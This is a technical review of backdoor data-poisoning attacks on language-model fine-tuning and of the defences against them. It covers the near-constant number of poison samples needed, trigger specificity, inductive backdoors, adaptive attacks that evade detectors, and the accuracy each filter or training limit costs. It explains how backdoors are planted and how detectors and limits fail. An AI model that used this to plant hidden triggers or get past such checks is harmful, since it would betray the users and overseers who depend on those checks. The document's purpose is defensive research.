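Most tests of filters and limits vary the poisoning rate, as if the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked for every size of model. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

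Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the ASR still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In one experiment, the trigger made that model answer English questions in German. The ASR rose above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

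For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. To reach an ASR of 50%, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore forces the attacker to supply only about three more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results too, so these numbers are rough.

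The trigger that the model learned was also fairly exact. One Llama model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of the triggered requests but refused 93% of requests that contained a similar-looking phrase. A tester who guessed a phrase close to the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. Much heavier poisoning can make a model misbehave even without the trigger. Li and colleagues trained five models to carry out commands on a computer, with half of the examples poisoned, and four of them ran the attacker's command in at least 70% of cases without the trigger, which ordinary testing would catch quickly.

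The number of examples an attacker needs is nearly constant only for a given model and behaviour. In Li and colleagues' test, with 31 poisoned examples out of 187, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the model. For every poisoned example in their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Clarke and colleagues found that such clean counterparts help to single out the trigger, so poison without them might be less effective.

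### Small numbers in large datasets

If 50 poisoned examples are enough, a larger dataset makes filtering harder but leaves the attacker's task almost unchanged. The table shows this for a hypothetical filter that catches all 50 but also flags 3% of the clean examples, about the share that *GradSentry* removed from unpoisoned data. The third column gives the distance at which Tran and colleagues' proof guarantees that the clean and poisoned groups separate, where σ is the bound on the spread within each group.

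| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Distance between group averages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 11σ | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 35σ | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 110σ | 1.6% |

Any filter that wrongly flags a constant share of clean examples suffers the same fall in precision. In the largest dataset, someone trying to work out the attacker's goal would have to read about 3,000 flagged examples to find the 50 poisoned ones.

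*GradSentry* kept its perfect recall at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 34 to 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 3,401 to 5,000. Those are realistic numbers for an attack, but the datasets were small. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 50 high scores might not form a visible peak, and the filter would then fall back on its fixed threshold.

A filter with high recall can also miss enough poisoned examples for a backdoor to work. In the earlier example of a filter and a limit used together, a recall of 95% left 12 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 5,000. For a dataset of that size, Souly and colleagues' formula gives an attack success rate of about 21% with 12 poisoned examples and about 57% with 20. A recall of 95% might therefore be good enough against an attacker with 100 examples, where it would miss about 5, but much too low against one with 500, where it would miss about 25.

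Voting among models benefits from more clean data because its certificate is the number of added examples it can tolerate, and that number can grow with the number of models. With shards of 100 examples, a dataset of 1,000 gives ten voting models and a certificate of at most five added examples. A dataset of 100,000 gives 1,000 models and a certificate of up to 500, far more than the 50 to 90 that worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most poisoned shards would also contain just one poisoned example, probably too few to plant a backdoor in that shard's model. The certificate is lower when the models agree less strongly, and an attacker can supply more examples.

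### What a small number means for limits

Zhu and colleagues found that their defence weakened as the poisoning rate rose, but their dataset had a fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose too. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this number may have mattered more than the rate. If so, limiting what a model can learn isn't safer with a large dataset just because poisoned examples make up a smaller share of it.

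Their results also cast doubt on limiting the number of epochs as a defence. The fine-tuned models were trained on each example only once, the strictest limit on epochs that Zhu and colleagues tried, and still learned the backdoors. If a dataset contains 50 poisoned examples, one epoch trains the model on all 50, however much clean data there is, and the clean examples do little to undo a rule that applies only when the trigger is present.

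Lowering the learning rate made the backdoor harder to implant but did not prevent it. With 1,000 training examples, raising the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 poisoned examples at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as high. The lowest rate would be a useful defence against someone who can insert 50 examples, but probably not against someone who can insert 100, and defenders seldom know how many to expect.

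Evidence about low rank is mixed here too. Li and colleagues could not plant the command-running backdoor in their small models with LoRA and had to switch to full fine-tuning, which favours limiting what a model can learn. In another test, however, they used a version of LoRA at rank 64, with a long Shakespeare-style quotation as the trigger. Twenty poisoned examples out of 440 were enough to make the models comply with 56% to 96% of triggered harmful requests.

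The defender can also choose the order of the data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. A company that knows which of its data to trust could therefore train on that part last, but Luong and Chen's results suggest that LoRA may not erase the backdoor even then.

### A trigger that no training example contains

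All the filters described so far look for poisoned examples, so they can prevent a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data, as long as they can detect the poison that causes it. Backdoors that transfer between languages are one example. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on two larger models, BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, in which poison in one or two languages produced a backdoor that also worked in more than ten others, generally with an ASR above 90%. If poisoned English data caused a backdoor in French, a filter that removed the English poison would remove the cause of the French backdoor too.

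In tests with three smaller models, Li and colleagues found no transfer between languages in any of 24 comparisons. They suspect that models of this size don't represent different languages similarly enough. However, at least one of the models had hardly learned the backdoor in English, where its attack success rate was about 1%, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

Filtering has a more serious problem if the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger in any form. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training data, and they conclude that defenders can't rely on filtering alone.

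The hardest case is an inductive backdoor, in which the examples look harmless and the model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour from what it has already learned. Suppose a dataset trains a model to speak as a character from a novel, and every example comes from his honest youth. The model may have learned in pretraining that the character becomes a swindler at 50. A prompt that gives his age as 50 might then make the model deceive the user, although no example in the dataset mentions that age or contains a lie.

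A filter has almost nothing to flag in such a dataset, because every answer is harmless and suits its question, and the answers needn't share any odd wording. Someone who read the whole dataset might recognise the character and wonder how his story ends, but scores for individual examples can't show that the answers together describe him.

A limit on updates can work without recognising the trigger, but only if the backdoor is an exception to the main task or requires a different change in the weights. Neither is true here. All the examples teach the model to play the same character, and it learns the backdoor by learning to play that character. The dishonest behaviour comes from pretraining, so the update doesn't have to contain it. Stopping training early enough to prevent the backdoor would probably also prevent the model from learning the character. Restricting updates to a trusted subspace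 could block the backdoor if the subspace excluded this kind of role-play, but then the model couldn't learn a harmless version of the task either.

An attack that uses harmless-looking data can be easier to stop when it depends on excessive training. Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses only ten harmless question-answer pairs and no trigger. It lowered the share of harmful requests refused from 74% to 6% for a 3-billion-weight Llama model and from 100% to 22% for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. Content filters would have had nothing to remove. But the attack trained the models on the same ten questions for at least 20 epochs, and the researchers recommend monitoring training or limiting overfitting. Limiting what the model can learn has a clear advantage over filtering here, provided that the defender decides how long to train.

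### Another model or another kind of attack

A defence can also fail against a familiar trigger if the model or the method of attack is new. Li and colleagues tested defences designed for one stage, such as training or the repair of a finished model, against attacks from another, and found that they rarely worked. Results also depended on the type of model and on whether it had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

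Safe LoRA repairs a finished adapter by projecting part of it onto directions associated with a model's safety training. Against the Shakespeare-style backdoor, it lowered the attack success rate from 62% to 36% on a Qwen model without safety training, but left it at 100% on the smallest Llama model. Against a backdoored adapter that the attacker had trained separately and merged with a useful one, it lowered the attack success rate by at most four percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this small reduction to the attacker having put the backdoor in parts of the network that the safety directions describe poorly.

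Another repair method, Antidote, deletes weights that appear harmful. On a Llama model with safety training, it cut the ASR from 84% to 44%. But on the version without safety training, the ASR rose from 64% to 98%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered when no trigger was present rose from 4% to 88%.

These experiments were small, and the attack gave unstable results. Before any defence was applied, it succeeded on the Qwen model with safety training 56% of the time in one experiment but 4% and 8% in two others. Each test used 50 prompts, so one prompt changed the attack success rate by two percentage points. Differences of about ten points between defences may be due to chance, but the damage Antidote did is too large to be due to chance.

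Safe LoRA and Antidote both work after training. SaLoRA is a closer test of limiting updates because it keeps LoRA updates out of directions associated with safety while the model trains. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, both models that Li and colleagues tested refused 99% of harmful requests. When 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, SaLoRA lowered the attack success rate only from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. This data had no trigger, so the result doesn't directly measure how well SaLoRA stops backdoors. It does show that a constraint can preserve safe behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning and still give little protection against deliberate poison.

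Detection also depends on the model. BEAT detects triggered inputs by placing each input next to a harmful request and checking whether the model's response to that request changes. Its developers reported an average AUROC of 99.6%, where 100% means perfect separation of triggered and clean inputs and 50% is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues measured 4% and 10% on two models without safety training. BEAT consistently rated the clean inputs as more suspicious because it relies on the model refusing harmful requests, which these models had never properly learned to do. BEAT checks a model in use rather than filtering training data, but the best threshold for *GradSentry* also depended on the model.

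### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers have repeatedly weakened detectors by designing attacks for a particular detector. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they reviewed considered such an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). In their introduction, they describe such tests as almost non-existent, which doesn't fit their count. They also point out that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works. A defence that stops one adaptive attack may still fail against others.

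There is less evidence about limits on updates than about filters. The most direct evidence comes from Polly's two adaptive attacks, which had success rates of 8% and 85%. Limits aren't necessarily more robust than filters just because fewer researchers have reported breaking them.

Filtering relies on poisoned examples looking unusual, but an adaptive attacker writes those examples and can try to make them look ordinary. Limiting what the model can learn does not depend on how the examples look, but the attacker still chooses which behaviour to plant and can choose one close to what the limit allows.

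The defender has an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. A company can run several filters that work in different ways, or try a new one on data it collected years ago. It can also keep its trusted pool private, so an attacker can't easily calculate which updates the subspace permits. These precautions make it harder to design poison around the defence, but they don't help if an ordinary trigger and target already get past it.

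## What each approach costs legitimate fine-tuning

Both approaches make fine-tuning less effective even when nobody has poisoned the data, in large part because the model fails to learn rare but legitimate examples. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 question-answer pairs concern a product it no longer sells. A filter may delete them because they look unlike the other pairs, and a model with limited capacity may never learn them because there are so few. Either way, customers who ask about the old product get wrong answers.

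### Why rare examples matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such losses. He treats the examples with one label as a mixture of subpopulations, just as photographs labelled "bird" are a mixture of species, angles and backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. A model may be unable to label a rare one correctly until it has seen an example, and if there is only one example, the model has to memorise it. Feldman measures memorisation of example i as

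mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

How much memorising an example helps depends on how often similar cases come up. Suppose the company's data contains a single question about a damaged parcel. If one customer in 1,000 asks such a question, memorising the answer will improve one future reply in 1,000. If only one in ten million does, the company gains almost nothing. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a model can't learn the useful rare cases without also memorising useless ones.

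Feldman proves that a model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is an average over the frequencies that subpopulations might have. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once.

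Feldman works this out for n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. Fitting none of them adds about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. For a task with ten equally common classes, Feldman puts the increase at about 7 points, presumably because a blind guess is right one time in ten. That is a large increase when the best possible error for the task is about 15%.

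The theory assumes that the model can't infer rare labels from the other examples, which is less true of a pretrained model than of one trained from scratch. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

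Zheng and Jiang (2022) tested the theory on text with a small language model in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They estimated how much the model's confidence in each training label would fall if that example counted for less in training. Among film reviews, the most memorised examples tended to mix praise and criticism. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the most memorised examples included a pair that required the model to treat "keyboard" and "piano" as equivalent, a match that occurred only twice in the training data.

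Deleting the 30% most memorised film reviews, which were the unusual ones, lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, about twice the 0.70 points lost by deleting a random 30%. Neither loss was large. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

A backdoor fits Feldman's description of a rare subpopulation. The "Quartz ledger" questions are few, their answers follow a consistent rule, and the model can't work out that rule from the other 980 pairs. A model good at learning rare cases will therefore tend to learn the backdoor too, and a defence that prevents this is likely to affect some legitimate rare cases.

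Differential privacy limits memorisation by capping the influence of every training example, and this reduces accuracy. Feldman cites experiments in which a model trained with privacy reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the same model without it. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without.

### Clean examples lost to a filter

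The recall and F1 figures in *GradSentry* are enough to calculate how many clean examples each filter deletes. Take WebQA with a rare-word trigger, scaled to 1,000 examples of which 100 are poisoned. If a filter catches TP poisoned examples, misses FN and deletes FP clean ones, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which rearranges to

FP = 2TP × (1/F1 − 1) − FN

The number of clean examples a filter deleted can be calculated from its recall and F1. For every 100 poisoned examples, GradSentry deleted about 80 clean ones (100% recall, 71.50% F1) and CUBE deleted about 182 (100% recall, 52.31% F1). GraCeFul deleted almost no clean examples, but it missed 11.47% of the poison (88.53% recall, 93.92% F1).

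| Filter | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples deleted | Clean accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 39.4% |
| GradSentry | 0 | 80 | 39.7% |
| CUBE | 0 | 182 | 38.7% |
| GraCeFul | 11 | 0 | 39.4% |

CUBE deleted a fifth of the 900 clean examples, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On a set of conversational questions with several trigger words, it deleted almost half of the clean examples (calculated with the same formula), but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.7%. CUBE's largest accuracy loss in the 16 settings was 4.9 points, on WebQA with a style trigger.

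Chance can produce differences larger than that. On the trivia questions with a fixed-sentence trigger, GraCeFul removed all the poisoned examples and nothing else, and GradSentry removed the same examples plus about one clean one. The two models therefore trained on nearly identical data, but their accuracies were 54.6% and 62.4%. These experiments can rule out a very large average drop in accuracy from filtering, but they can't measure a small one.

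Losing a rare skill would also barely change average accuracy. If 1% of the test questions require that skill, and a filter deletes every training example of it, accuracy on those questions might fall from 60% to zero. The average would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as it did for CUBE in the table.

The deleted clean examples may be mostly rare ones, though nobody has shown this. GradSentry argues that poisoned examples score highly because they add something new. If so, a clean example that teaches the model something new should also score highly.

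The developers reply that the filter doesn't simply remove atypical examples, since it keeps nearly everything in most unpoisoned datasets. But it deleted 10.6% of the unpoisoned WebQA data, or about 362 of 3,401 examples. Comparing those examples with the rest would show whether the filter removes particular topics or kinds of question.

### A rare task under a limit on learning

The evidence is more direct for limits on what a model can learn. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles, so that sorting the articles by topic was a legitimate task that made up 6% of the data. They applied their three limits and measured accuracy on each task separately.

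| Limit | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32, then 1 | 94.56% → 92.20% | 95.42% → 71.21% |
| 10 epochs, then 1 | 94.95% → 93.68% | 92.79% → 83.92% |
| Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, then 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94.23% → 91.93% | 93.05% → 69.13% |

The tightest bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the main task, film reviews, and by 24 points on the rare task, news articles, where the model made roughly six times as many mistakes as before. On a test with the same mixture as the training data, average accuracy would fall by 3.7 points, which a careful tester might notice. If news articles made up only 0.5% of the test, the average would fall by about 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the film reviews.

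The same bottleneck did more damage to a backdoor of similar size. With 5% of the film reviews poisoned, it held the rare-word attack to a success rate of 11%, about the same as for a model with no backdoor, while the news task still reached 71%. One reason may be that a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about news topics. Another is that the news articles don't contradict the film reviews, whereas a poisoned review has the opposite label from a clean one with nearly the same words.

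Some legitimate examples contradict the majority. A shop might accept returns within 30 days, except for headphones, which customers can't return. A few pairs about headphones would then conflict with many about other products, much as the "Quartz ledger" pairs conflict with ordinary questions. The news experiment probably understates the harm to learning exceptions like this.

A looser limit lets the model learn more from rare tasks but may also let it learn backdoors. With a bottleneck of 6, accuracy on the news articles was 89.82%, and accuracy on the film reviews fell by only about one point. But even with a tighter bottleneck of 4, a fixed-sentence attack had still succeeded 98% of the time. The company could instead write more examples of the rare cases itself, so that they are no longer rare. Repeating the rare examples in the untrusted data would be risky, because some of them might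 be poisoned.

### When low rank costs accuracy

The bottleneck is much tighter than the ordinary LoRA that most people use, so its effect on legitimate fine-tuning doesn't show how much performance ordinary LoRA loses. Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B either on instructions with answers or on billions of tokens of raw text, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table shows the share of test problems each method solved at the best or reported point in training.

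| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming instructions | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | – | 62.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw program code | – | – | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | – | – | 20.3% | 29.3% |

For programming instructions, low ranks performed much worse than full fine-tuning, and only rank 256 matched it. For mathematics instructions, rank 64 nearly matched it. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data. With raw text instead of instructions, even rank 256 fell short of full fine-tuning.

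Models trained with low rank also forgot less of what they already knew. After training on programming instructions, the average score on three tests of general knowledge and common sense was 51% with rank 64 and 41% with full fine-tuning. A user who wants to add a skill without losing others may therefore want to limit the update even if nobody is attacking. On a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, LoRA matched the chat quality of full fine-tuning even at lower ranks.

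*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning if the user applies it to all layers and the adapter has enough capacity for the dataset. The study tested ranks from 1 to 512 on newer Llama and Qwen models and measured the loss, which is more sensitive than a benchmark score. The adapters had enough capacity for small and medium-sized instruction datasets. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for each answer, rank 1 was enough.

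The study also gives a rough way to estimate capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per trained parameter, and that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. If each of the company's 1,000 pairs has 100 tokens, memorising the whole dataset takes at most about 100,000 bits, so even a rank-1 adapter has about sixty times the capacity it needs.

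Low rank would therefore barely impair this company's legitimate fine-tuning, but it would also offer little protection. The 20 poisoned pairs contain only 2,000 tokens, and an adapter with so much unused capacity can easily store the backdoor rule. A rank low enough to rule out a backdoor by this measure would also leave no capacity for the legitimate task.

The estimate is too rough to predict accuracy. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters, which can store about 80 million bits, and the programming dataset has 73 million tokens. That is consistent with the adapter's poor result. But a rank-64 adapter has four times the capacity, and the share of problems the model solved with it was still 8 points lower than with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines acknowledge that they can't yet make accurate forecasts.

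Research from 2026 suggests that how much limiting what a model can learn harms legitimate fine-tuning depends mainly on how much the training data adds to what the model knows. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on a compressed 4-billion-weight Qwen model to teach it invented associations based on map data. At lower ranks, the model learned fewer facts but kept more of its unrelated abilities. The pattern was weaker for mathematics, where training mostly strengthens skills the model already has. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise reports that an adapter can store a limited amount of knowledge, which increases with rank.

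The losses can be modest. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated the knowledge of a 1-billion-weight model and found that the smallest LoRA configurations did slightly worse than full training, while higher ranks matched or slightly exceeded it. LoRA did better on raw text here than in Biderman and colleagues' work, although the models and tests differed. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught a model to plan with unfamiliar software tools. The F1 for its choice of tools rose from 0.56 at rank 8 to 0.65 at rank 32, then dipped to 0.63 at rank 64.

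*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank on procedures with many steps, in all three areas tested, including travel and insurance. In the travel model, the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of the full update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). But LoRA's scores on the travel task fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose, so too low a rank can't be the only reason for its poor results.

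An adapter may also use less of its capacity than its rank suggests. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA updates spread over far fewer directions than their rank allows. If so, lowering the rank from 64 to 32 might have little effect on either the legitimate task or a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues found that low rank also makes random label errors more damaging, which is a drawback for anyone whose data contains careless mistakes.

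### Computing, trusted data and people's time

Filtering adds a step before training. *GradSentry* takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion weights, so 5,000 examples take about two to four minutes and 100,000 take between 33 and 83 minutes. These times come from data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, and smaller machines would be slower. *GradSentry* stores only one score per example. GraCeFul's clustering may have to compare every pair of examples, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 examples and 5 billion for 100,000.

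LoRA reduces the computation needed for training. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² each to compute the output, pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the last step with much smaller calculations, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr at rank r. When N is 4,096 and r is 8, this is 67% of the work of full fine-tuning. A company that already uses LoRA gets no further saving, though training for one epoch instead of ten cuts the work by 90%.

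Choosing a limit can use up some of the savings, since each setting the company tries requires another training run. The runs can't show which setting stops an unknown backdoor, and some settings reduce performance much more than others. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the lowest learning rate lowered the score on the news task by 24 points, while training for one epoch lowered it by 9. A defender who chooses the strictest setting to be safe accepts the larger loss on every dataset, poisoned or not. Keeping a separate test set for each known rare case would at least let the defender measure that loss.

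Several defences also require material the defender trusts. MuScleLoRA needs a few dozen clean examples, RFTC needs a small model without the backdoor, and Polly's subspace needs a pool of adapters for the same base model. A company that switches to a new base model would have to build or find another pool. GradSentry and the simplest limits on training need no trusted data.

Filters also create work for reviewers. On WebQA, GradSentry flags 180 of every 1,000 examples, CUBE flags 282 and GraCeFul flags 89. At 20 seconds per example, reviewing them would take 60, 94 and 30 minutes respectively. The reviewer can then put the clean examples back, which removes most of the damage to rare cases. Reviewers need to know the subject well enough, though, to spot a wrong date in a medical record, which is less obvious than an invitation to click on a link.

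### Which users pay the most

Both approaches interfere little with fine-tuning a model to sort reviews or answer in a certain tone. Such tasks are common in the data, the model already has most of the necessary skills, and losing some clean examples hardly matters.

Teaching new facts is harder under either approach. Each fact may appear in only one or two examples, so a filter that deletes those examples removes the fact altogether. Zheng and colleagues found that low rank also reduces how many facts the model can learn. A company adding its product catalogue to a model would probably do better with a filter, a higher rank and a person to review the flagged examples.

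Users with unusual tasks lose the most when fine-tuning is limited to a trusted subspace, because the pool of existing adapters may cover their tasks poorly. Their tasks may also need a high rank, as with programming instructions or long procedures. GradSentry doesn't compare their examples with other people's tasks, but its false-alarm rate on code or contracts is unknown.

Adapter capacity is rarely a problem for people with small datasets. Each deleted example matters more to them, but they also have fewer flagged examples to review. People who use a provider's fine-tuning service may have no access to gradients or control over the form of the update. They can still filter the data with a method that needs only the text, or compute gradients on an open model and hope the scores also apply to the provider's model. Some services also let them choose the number of epochs.
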